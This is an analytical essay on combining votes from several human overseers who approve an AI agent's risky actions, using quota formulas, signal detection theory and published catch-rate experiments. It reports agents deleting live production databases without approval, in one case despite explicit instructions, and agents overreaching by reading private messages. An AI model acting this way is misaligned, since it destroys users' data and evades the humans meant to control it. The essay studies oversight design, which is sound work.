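# Combining the judgments of several human overseers who disagree about an AI agent's action

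## What several overseers of an AI agent have to decide

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a user's goal over many steps, making its own plan and carrying it out with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database connection. Some steps can do serious damage, so organisations often make the agent wait for a person's permission before taking them. When several people have to give permission, they may disagree, so the organisation needs a rule for combining their answers into one decision.

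Suppose a company sells booking software to hotels, and its AI agent is investigating why some guests receive two invoices. The agent traces the fault to 40,000 rows in the production database, which customers are using, and asks to delete those rows as duplicates. Three overseers, meaning people with the authority to approve or refuse an agent's action before it runs, have to decide: a database engineer, a security officer and the head of customer support. Deleting the rows will end the double invoices if they are all duplicates, but if some are genuine bookings, guests will arrive at hotels that have no record of their reservations.

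In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reported an outage of more than 30 hours and quoted the founder, Jer Crane, who said that no confirmation request had come first. Fortune (2025) covered a similar case the previous summer, in which an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped records on more than 1,200 executives from a live database, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. No overseer got the chance to judge the action in either case. A rule for combining overseers' votes matters only if the agent cannot act without the result. Instructing the agent to wait is not enough, so the software around it has to block the action until the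 result is in.

### The approval step and human oversight

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists human approval among the controls on an agent, along with access limits and automatic guardrails. It also grades deployments by how much the human does. At one end a person reviews every action, and at the other the agent works alone and somebody may audit it afterwards. In between, the agent asks for approval before significant steps, such as writing to a database, or only before critical ones, such as deleting a database.

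Reviewing every action is rarely attractive, because the user loses much of the benefit of having an agent. People value agents because they work with some autonomy, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common compromise in which software first blocks actions that match a list of dangerous ones, then allows those that match a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a human. Overseers therefore see only some of the agent's requests, and these are probably harder than average.

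The proposal the overseers see also rests on the agent's own interpretation of its task. In Passi and Singh's account, a user hands over both the work and the judgment of how to do it, because a language model interprets the goal and plans the steps, which a second layer of software then executes. An overseer therefore has to check whether the command will do what the agent's description claims and whether that serves what the user wanted. In the booking example, the deletion command may be written correctly, but the agent may be wrong that the rows are duplicates.

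A request may also combine acceptable and harmful actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, includes a scenario in which a malicious insider tells an update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. Some platforms let the reviewer separate the two. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject a request. For comparing voting rules, an edit counts as a refusal of the original request followed by a vote on a new one, so overseers answer a yes-or-no question each time.

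Approving actions in advance is one form of human oversight, which researchers and regulators define in slightly different ways. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe it as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it, and they are effective if they make harm less likely and less severe. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks for the active involvement of at least one human operator and concentrates on the period before a system's output takes effect. The EDPS counts oversight as meaningful if that involvement improves the decisions, and otherwise as a formality.

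European law defines overseers' powers more specifically than the procedures for using them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, for example by stopping them or overriding their output. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

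These definitions all allow for several overseers, but none includes a procedure for when they disagree. When Gaube and colleagues discuss oversight by more than one person, they mostly mean a division of labour in which an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert takes the borderline cases, and developers follow the system's behaviour over time. A panel that votes on the same action is a narrower arrangement, and it needs a voting rule as well as a list of duties.

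### Errors, delay and notation

A panel can make two kinds of error: a false approval, which lets a harmful action run, and a false refusal, which blocks a safe and useful one. Delay also does harm, even when the panel decides correctly. Hotel guests, for example, keep receiving two invoices while the three overseers deliberate.

Let *n* be the number of overseers and *k* the approval quota, which is the number of approvals an action needs to run. For a single overseer, let *a* be the chance of approving a safe action and *b* the chance of approving a harmful one. The overseer's false refusal rate is 1 − *a*, and the false approval rate is *b*. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions the overseer refuses, is 1 − *b*. The values of *a* and *b* may differ between overseers.

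Neither number means much without the other. A faultless overseer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. An overseer who refuses every request also has *b* = 0, and so catches every harmful action, but has *a* = 0 too, which makes the agent useless. One who approves every request without reading it has *a* = *b* = 1. In both of these cases *a* equals *b*, so the vote carries no information about the action. A panel has its own chance of approving a safe action and its own chance of approving a harmful one, and both depend on the members' individual chances and the rule used to combine their votes.

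The number of errors also depends on how many safe and harmful requests arrive. Suppose, with invented figures, that one overseer with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2 receives 1,000 safe requests and 10 harmful ones. On average, the overseer refuses 50 of the safe requests and approves 2 of the harmful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes, since losing two databases would do far more harm than postponing 50 clean-ups, while sending two badly worded emails would not.

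### Four families of rule

Most ways of combining the votes fall into four families, which differ in how they treat a split panel. The last column shows this for three overseers.

| Rule | The action runs if | Two approve, one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule (unanimity) | all *n* overseers approve | blocked |
| Majority rule | more than half approve | runs |
| Majority with veto power | nobody vetoes and a majority approves | runs if the refusal is a dissent, blocked if it is a veto |
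| Weighted rule | the approvers' combined weight reaches a threshold | depends on who refuses |

The veto rule and majority rule are both quotas, which release an action if at least *k* of the *n* overseers approve it. Under the veto rule, *k* = *n*, so a panel of three needs three approvals. Under majority rule, *k* is the smallest whole number above *n*/2, so the same panel needs two. With *k* = 1, any one overseer can release the action.

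Majority with veto power lets each overseer approve, dissent or veto. If the head of customer support would rather keep the rows, she can dissent, which does not stop the deletion on its own, or veto, which does. A single *b* no longer fully describes her, because it matters how often she vetoes a harmful action and how often she only dissents.

A weighted rule counts some overseers' votes more than others. Suppose the database engineer's vote counts for two, her two colleagues' votes count for one each, and releasing the action takes a total of three. The engineer and either colleague can then release the action, but the two colleagues cannot release it without her, so she effectively has a veto.

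Engineers have begun to write such rules into the software that governs agents, though not always for human voters. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives a formula for combining evaluators' votes on a proposed change. The change fails if any evaluator from a designated subgroup with veto authority rejects it, or if total rejections reach a set limit. It passes if neither happens and approvals reach the quota. Otherwise, the decision is escalated to another person or body. This is close to majority with veto power, except that only some voters hold a veto and the quota need not be a majority.

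*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which automated verifiers vote on an agent's proposed changes to a wireless network. A change runs only if every vote received is an approval. A single veto rejects it, and a mixed result without a veto goes to a human, who still has to decide whether to run or block the change.

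### Blocking as the default

An action usually stays blocked until the overseers approve it. Bengio and colleagues find that, across the major agent platforms, the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a human, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A quota also blocks by default, because it counts approvals. If the veto rule applies and the security officer is asleep, her silence blocks the deletion just as a refusal would. The wireless design, however, counts only the votes that arrive, so a missing verifier does not stop a change that all the others approve.

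Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an AI system's output, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. Under monitoring, unlike approval, the action goes ahead by default, so it still happens if the monitor is asleep.

This makes a vote on an agent's request unlike an election between two candidates, in which a fair rule should treat both the same. There is good reason to treat approval and refusal differently, because the agent can usually resubmit a refused request the next day with better evidence, while deleted rows may be impossible to recover. It can also be unclear at the time whether a loss is permanent. Farrant quotes Crane as writing that three months of reservations were gone, but two days after the incident Crane confirmed that the company had its data back.

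Blocking an action can be riskier than allowing it. If an agent asks to close a security hole while an intruder is inside the network, every hour of waiting adds to the damage. An overseer judging whether an action is harmful therefore has to compare it with what will happen if it does not run, and for some requests that comparison favours approving them quickly.

### Why overseers disagree

Suppose the engineer and the security officer approve the deletion but the head of customer support refuses. There are at least three quite different explanations for their disagreement.

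She may have information her colleagues lack, such as a call from a hotel that morning about a group booking in which forty guests share one name and one arrival date. Or all three may have looked at the same sample of rows and read it differently. The engineer takes a matching name and date as proof of a duplicate, while she thinks it proves very little. Or they may agree on the facts and the forecast, for example that about one deleted row in a thousand will turn out to be a genuine booking, but have different values and so disagree about whether correct invoices justify stranding forty guests. The vote is two approvals and one refusal in all three cases, so the panel can't tell from the count alone which kind of dispute it is having.

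When overseers disagree because they have different information or interpret it differently, there is a right answer. The rows are either duplicates or not, and somebody with enough time could find out. Each vote is then evidence about a fact. "Safe" and "harmful" mean the same to everyone, a researcher could in principle measure *a* and *b*, and probability theory can be used to calculate how often a given rule reaches the correct decision. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, becomes relevant once overseers adjust their votes to the rule or to one another.

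A disagreement about values may have no such answer. If the three agree on how many guests will lose a booking, inspecting the database later cannot show which of them is right. The same deletion is harmful by one overseer's standard and safe by another's, so *a* and *b* have no fixed meaning until somebody chooses a standard. Social choice theory fits this case because it studies how to derive a collective decision from individual preferences and what requirements the procedure can reasonably be expected to meet.

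Sometimes an outside standard settles the disagreement. If the company's contracts forbid any loss of customer records, the head of support is right, even if the engineer would have tolerated some loss. But contracts and statutes don't cover every case. Langer and colleagues concluded from their seminar that effective oversight needs normative judgment beyond what the law prescribes. Gaube and colleagues count judgments about justice and fairness as part of an overseer's work. They also allow one oversight task to have several goals, such as safety first and operational efficiency second, and two conscientious people can easily disagree about how to balance them.

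Overseers may also disagree because their interests conflict, though this often looks like a conflict of values. The security officer may be held responsible for every breach but for none of the delays, which gives her a reason to refuse requests she believes are safe. There is a right answer in that case, and she may know it, but her vote is poor evidence of what she knows. In a talk in the same seminar report, Sarah Sterz and Markus Langer say that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. Better information would give the panel access to the facts but would not change the officer's incentives.

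## How well one person judges an agent's action

The results of a voting rule depend on the probability that a single overseer approves a safe action (*a*) and the probability that they approve a harmful one (*b*). The invented overseer with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2 refuses 80% of harmful actions. Researchers who measured people at similar tasks in 2026 found lower catch rates, below 14% in one large experiment.

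### Sensitivity and bias

An overseer who approves many harmful actions may be unable to tell them from safe ones, or she may have doubts but refuse only when she is nearly certain. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as whether a faint sound was present, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check the output of AI systems. They use "sensitivity" for the ability to detect errors and "response bias" for the tendency to report an error on given evidence, which for an overseer means how readily she approves an action.

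In the standard version of the theory, each request gives the overseer an impression of danger, which the theory treats as a number. Impressions from safe actions follow a bell curve centred on 0. Those from harmful actions follow an equally wide curve centred on *d*′, measured in standard deviations. She approves when the impression falls below her threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

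*a* = Φ(*t*) and *b* = Φ(*t* − *d*′).

An overseer's sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well she tells safe actions from harmful ones. Her bias, *t*, measures how readily she approves actions of either kind. Suppose *d*′ = 1. With *t* = 1.64, she approves 95% of safe actions and 74% of harmful ones. If she lowers *t* to 0.5, she approves only 31% of harmful actions, but she also refuses 31% of safe ones. Her catch rate, the share of harmful actions she refuses, rises from 26% to 69%, although she is no better at telling the two kinds apart. The catch rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate her sensitivity, which depends on her approval rates for both safe actions (*a*) and harmful actions (*b*), since *d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*).

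A panel's approval rule works much like a single overseer's threshold for approving an action. If the members approve too readily, the organisation can make the panel stricter by requiring more approvals, without changing anybody's habits. A panel can also combine weak evidence, because small clues noticed by several people may together be strong evidence. But no rule can extract information that the votes do not contain. Suppose three overseers don't read the requests, and each approves 95% of them at random. Requiring all three to approve blocks more requests than relying on one overseer, but no more accurately, because the panel approves 0.95³, or about 86%, of both the safe and the harmful actions.

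### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on how people approve an agent's commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had been approving its commands one by one. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the commands and blocks risky ones. For the experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

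Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, so adding their refusals would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

The testers' catch rate also fell with the number of prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more, while the automated check's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these rates compare testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

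Overseers at work may do better than these testers did. The project was artificial, and a tester who approved a destructive command faced no consequences. The danger existed only as text in a prompt, so studying what the agent had been doing would not have explained the command. But the command was clearly dangerous, and a real one may be harder to recognise. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automated check beats manual approval.

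Every tester decided alone, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about panels. It also can't show whether all testers catch about one dangerous command in seven or whether one tester in seven reads every prompt, because each tester saw only one planted command. In the second case, an organisation choosing its overseers could look for the careful ones.

Anthropic also does not give a refusal rate for the safe commands in these sessions, and without one the 13.6% could reflect poor sensitivity, a strong readiness to say yes, or both. As a rough substitute, we can use Anthropic's figure from ordinary use, where Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If harmful requests are rare, nearly all of those prompts are for safe actions, so *a* must also be close to 0.97. Combining that with the testers' *b* of 0.864 gives a *d*′ of about 0.8, though the two numbers come from different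 people in different settings.

A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful oversight. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a faultless overseer approves 99%. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but rejecting a plan is also an easy way to steer the agent, so users may reject plans that are unwelcome but not dangerous.

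Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

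*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that measured both rates needed to calculate *d*′. In it, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day in which an agent made 18 requests. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching requests and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.8.

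These conditions were easier than those in Anthropic's study. Every request was in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount, more than a third of the requests were overreach, and the task ended after 18 decisions. Overreach can also be harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

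Yan's results also suggest that *b* depends on how oversight is arranged as well as on the person. Another group first set standing rules for types of action, and mostly chose to be asked each time. That group then approved 67% of the requests it saw from the same set of seven, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action without setting rules first.

### Approving by habit

Approval fatigue is researchers' term for the decline in attention under a stream of requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Attention does not decline equally for all requests, since 77% said they look harder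 at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. Of the developers, 130 (64%) said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Approving without close review can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, and self-reports may be inaccurate in either direction.

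In the survey, 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes said they often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents reported the habit more often (70%) than those who did not (43%). This association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. An organisation therefore can't assume that a good code reviewer, or someone who knows the risks, will also oversee actions well.

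Records of actual reviews show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they left on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

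However, Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents improved and their code deserved more approvals. Signal detection theory gives this explanation some support, because a sensible overseer raises her threshold for rejecting a request when harmful requests become rarer. Even if she is right to raise it, she will miss a larger share of the harmful requests that remain.

### Missing errors despite looking

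Even an overseer who is trying misses some errors, often because the prompt leaves out what she needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In the booking example, the deletion command would look the same whether or not the 40,000 rows were duplicates. An overseer who sees only the command has a *d*′ near zero for that question, however careful she is.

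People also tend to stop looking when nothing seems wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes passed the visible checks but violated a requirement. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded as on those where they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed most of the misses.

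The programmers seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These samples are small, but they are some evidence that an overseer's *b* can change within a session.

People's judgments shift towards a proposed answer even when the right one is easy to work out. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, which made the proposal three points too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had set the proposed grade and the other half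 that an AI system had, then asked all of them for their own grade.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade. Labeling the proposal as an AI's widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The label's effect seems to depend on how competent teachers considered the grader, and they apparently took harshness as a sign of competence.

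For overseers, the gap that existed without the AI label matters more than the label's effect, which got more attention. Teachers who believed they were correcting a colleague still left nearly half of a three-point error uncorrected, even with the answer in front of them. An overseer also starts from a proposal, but usually has no list that marks its parts as right or wrong.

More time does not necessarily improve a person's judgment, because people tend to favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias). In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing it was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer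 even when it was wrong.

This happened because, as their written explanations show, they counted finding nothing that contradicted the model as support for it. Their research helped somewhat, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But participants answered 74% of the questions correctly, or 73% if they also received research guidance from the model, compared with 75% for GPT-4 alone. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, easier questions or a better-designed procedure might produce a different result. GPT-4 is also now an old model.

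The database engineer could make the same mistake. He opens a sample of the 40,000 rows, finds pairs with the same name and arrival date, and becomes more confident that they are duplicates, although a group booking would produce the same pairs. He would learn more by looking for evidence that the agent is wrong, such as separate payments for two matching rows.

### Realistic values for *a* and *b*

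Values between 0.94 and 0.97 for *a*, the chance of approving a safe action, fit both Yan's participants and the approval rate in Claude Code. Values of *b*, the chance of approving an unsafe action, vary far more. A value of about 0.4 is defensible for an overseer who gets a few requests in plain language and expects some of them to be bad. For a rare dangerous command in technical form, 0.86 is closer to the evidence, rising to 0.95 after fifty prompts. An overseer with *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.95 contributes almost nothing to a panel under any rule for combining judgments.

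A designated approver who sees one important request a week and is accountable for the result may do better than any of these people. The experiments all used artificial tasks, so they can't show how much better. An organisation that hasn't measured its own overseers' performance, for instance by planting harmless test requests among the real ones, has little basis for assuming that each overseer catches even half of the harmful actions.

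The choice of rule can change these values. If three overseers divide the requests, each reviews a third of them, but if every request needs all three approvals, each reviews all of them. An organisation that adds approvals to catch more errors may therefore lower each overseer's catch rate by increasing their workload.

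## How many approvals to require

The veto rule, majority rule and a rule under which one approval is enough differ in how many approvals they require (the approval quota). They are easiest to compare if we assume that overseers judge independently, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and that each votes according to her own judgment. Real overseers may do neither, but these assumptions isolate the effect of the quota.

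### The quota formula

Suppose each of *n* overseers approves a certain kind of action with probability *p*. The chance that one particular group of *j* overseers approves and all the others refuse is *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ. There are C(*n*, *j*) = *n*!/(*j*!(*n* − *j*)!) different groups of that size. Under a quota of *k*, the action's chance of running is therefore

*P*(*k*, *n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

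Replacing *p* with *a* gives the panel's chance of approving a safe action, and replacing it with *b* gives the chance of approving a harmful one. For three overseers, the formula gives *p*³ under the veto rule, 3*p*² − 2*p*³ under majority rule, and 1 − (1 − *p*)³ if one approval is enough.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, use this formula for committees that accept or reject investment projects. Their Type I error, rejecting a good project, corresponds to a false refusal, and their Type II error, accepting a bad one, to a false approval. They point out that requiring more approvals from a panel of fixed size makes it approve fewer good actions as well as fewer bad ones, so false approvals fall but false refusals rise. Adding members without requiring more approvals has the opposite effect. For example, a company that enlarges its panel from three overseers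 to five but still requires two approvals makes approval easier.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority rule comes from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters who judge independently and have the same chance *c* of being right. If *c* is above one half, a majority of three or more voters is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For example, the majority of three voters with *c* = 0.8 is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%.

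To see why, add two voters to an odd-sized group. They can change the result only if the existing margin is one vote. In that case, two correct newcomers will correct a wrong result, and two mistaken newcomers will overturn a right one. The first event is *c*/(1 − *c*) times as likely as the second, so adding the pair makes the majority more accurate if *c* is above one half. If *c* is below one half, each added pair makes the majority less accurate, and its accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows.

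An overseer's chance of being right, *c*, is *a* on safe actions and 1 − *b*, her catch rate, on harmful ones. The theorem applies to each kind of action separately, so majority rule reduces both errors only if *a* and 1 − *b* are both above one half.

Averaging an overseer's accuracy on safe and harmful requests can hide poor performance on the harmful ones. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and an overseer approves 97% of the safe ones and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones. She is right about 96% of all requests, which seems well above the accuracy Condorcet's jury theorem requires. A majority of three such overseers is right about 99% of requests, but so is a panel that approves every request without reading it. The majority is more accurate overall than a single overseer because it approves more of the safe requests, but it also approves more of the harmful ones.

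Some of the measured overseers do meet the condition, including Yan's participants, with *a* = 0.941 and *b* = 0.404. If three of them voted independently, a majority would catch 64% of the overreach and block only 1% of the necessary requests, both better than one participant alone. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game, played 40,000 times, in which players caught about two-thirds of the threats. A majority of three such players, voting independently, would catch 74%. The game's maker concedes that several prompts were ambiguous because players lacked context, and the players were presumably looking for threats because the game was about them.

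### Three overseers with measured error rates

For rare dangerous commands in technical form, the evidence suggests a quota on the other side of one half. Anthropic's figures give *a* = 0.97 for ordinary users of Claude Code and *b* = 0.864 for the paid testers. These are different populations, so nobody has observed an overseer with both values. The table applies the quota formula to panels of hypothetical overseers who have both.

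| Panel and quota | Harmful actions caught | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Three, one approval is enough | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| Three, majority rule | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Three, veto rule | 35.5% | 8.7% |
| Sixteen, 15 approvals | 66.1% | 8.2% |
| Sixteen, veto rule | 90.4% | 38.6% |

Majority rule does worse than one person at catching harmful actions, as Condorcet's theorem implies when each person catches fewer than half of them. Each overseer notices the danger about one time in seven, and two of the three have to notice it to stop the action. With five overseers, three would have to notice it, and the panel would catch only 2% of harmful actions. Majority rule is good at removing false refusals, but these were already uncommon.

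Under the veto rule, an action is blocked if any overseer objects, so the catch rate rises to 1 − 0.864³, or about 35.5%. A single overseer's mistake can also block a safe action. Out of 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the panel of three would on average stop between three and four of the harmful ones and 86 of the safe ones. The panel catches considerably more harm than one overseer would, but still lets most of it through.

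Matching the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's automated check would take sixteen independent overseers, each with a veto, and they would block about 39% of safe actions. In a session with ten safe requests, at least one false refusal would be almost certain. As a rough comparison, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included any refusal by the automated check, and some of those refusals were no doubt justified. Adding vetoes from people like these is therefore not a sensible way for an organisation to catch nine in ten harmful commands.

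### The best quota for given stakes

Whether it is worth blocking 86 safe actions to stop three or four harmful ones depends on how serious each kind of error is and how common harmful requests are. Sah and Stiglitz use these factors to derive an exact rule for choosing *k*, the number of approvals required.

Let *s* be the share of requests that are harmful. Let *H* be the damage from one false approval divided by the benefit lost through one false refusal, so that *H* = 50 means a harmful action costs fifty times what a safe one is worth. Sah and Stiglitz combine the two in a single number, which in this notation is

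β = *sH*/(1 − *s*).

If β = 1, releasing every request unread would do exactly as much harm as good. A larger β means a worse stream of requests.

Now take the actions that receive exactly *k* approvals. Releasing them pays if the benefit from the safe ones among them at least equals the damage from the harmful ones. That is the case when

*L*(*k*) = (*a*/*b*)ᵏ × ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≥ β.

The likelihood ratio *L*(*k*) is how many times more likely exactly *k* approvals are for a safe action than for a harmful one. If overseers approve safe actions more often than harmful ones, *L*(*k*) rises with each extra approval, so the best quota is the smallest *k* for which *L*(*k*) reaches β.

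For the composite overseers, each approval multiplies the ratio by 0.97/0.864, or 1.12, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.03/0.136, or 0.22. An approval is weak evidence of safety because these overseers approve nearly everything. A refusal is much stronger evidence of danger, and it takes about thirteen approvals to outweigh one refusal. Majority rule works badly for these overseers because it lets two approvals override a refusal that carries far more information.

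With three overseers, *L*(3) is 1.415, *L*(2) is 0.278, *L*(1) is 0.055 and *L*(0) is 0.011. If 1% of requests are harmful, β is *H*/99, so the best rule changes when *H* equals 99 times one of these ratios. The table lists the resulting ranges of *H* for the composite overseers and for three people with the error rates of Yan's participants.

| Best rule for three overseers | Composite overseers | Yan's participants |
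|---|---|---|
| Let every action run unreviewed | below 1.1 | below 0.1 |
| One approval is enough | 1.1 to 5 | 0.1 to 2 |
| Majority rule | 5 to 28 | 2 to 53 |
| Veto rule | 28 to 140 | 53 to 1,250 |
| Refuse every action | above 140 | above 1,250 |

Suppose that ending the double invoices is worth $1,000 to the booking company, and that one in a hundred such deletions would destroy genuine reservations. If losing the reservations would cost $20,000, the composite overseers should decide by majority. If it would cost $50,000, each of them should have a veto. If it would cost $200,000, the company should not let the agent delete the rows even if all three approve.

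Sah and Stiglitz assume that some quota yields a profit, so their analysis leaves out that last possibility, which matters a great deal for weak overseers. Three approvals from the composite overseers lower the chance that an action is harmful from 1% to about 0.7%, which hardly justifies a risk that would otherwise be unacceptable. Three approvals from Yan's participants would lower it to 0.08%. Better judgment lets a panel handle a wider range of stakes, and no choice of quota can substitute for it.

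The benefit in these ratios is the value lost through a false refusal. If the agent can ask again the next day, a refusal costs the company one more day of double invoices and some staff time, perhaps $50 instead of the full $1,000. A $20,000 loss is then 400 times the cost of a false refusal, so the best choice is to block the deletion until somebody has investigated further.

The best quota depends as much on how often harmful requests arrive as on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the quota should be higher when the stream of projects is worse. Automatic filters tend to produce a worse stream, because they leave the doubtful cases to people. If 5% of the requests that reach the composite overseers are harmful, the veto rule is already best once the harm is about 5 times the benefit, and refusing everything is best once it is about 27 times the benefit. A quota that suited a team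 before it installed a filter may be too low afterwards.

Their Proposition I gives a rule that needs less arithmetic. The best quota is at or above a majority if β is greater than 1 and each person is more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. It is at or below a majority if both comparisons are reversed. Majority rule is optimal if the two errors are equally likely and β = 1. This last case rarely applies to approving agent actions, where the two errors usually differ in both likelihood and stakes.

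The proposition does not apply when the two comparisons favour different quotas, as they do for the composite overseers at *H* = 50. There β is about 0.5, which favours a lower quota, while their readiness to approve favours a higher one. The likelihood ratio shows that the veto rule is better in this case. An organisation with rare but serious failures will often be in this position, so it should calculate the ratio for itself.

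### What reviewing costs

The ranges above leave out the cost of the overseers' time. Sah and Stiglitz make the cost of evaluation central to their analysis because, they argue, perfect decisions would be easy to reach without it. For the composite overseers, including this cost removes most of the case for majority rule.

Suppose one of 100 requests is harmful and *H* = 20, which is within the range where majority rule is the best quota. Running every request brings 99 units of benefit and 20 of damage, a net gain of 79. Requiring approval from two of three overseers raises the net gain to 79.7. That increase is worth less than one safe action, and the company has to pay for 300 readings to get it. Unless a reading costs almost nothing, the company should skip the review or find somebody who reads more carefully.

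The veto rule more easily justifies the overseers' time. At *H* = 100, releasing all 100 requests produces a net loss of one unit and refusing them all gains nothing, while giving three overseers a veto each produces a net gain of about 26. Each reading is then worth nearly a tenth of a safe action. Whether that is enough depends on the action. An engineer may need half a day to check 40,000 database rows carefully, whereas the composite overseers' catch rate comes from people who clicked through prompts.

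### Larger panels

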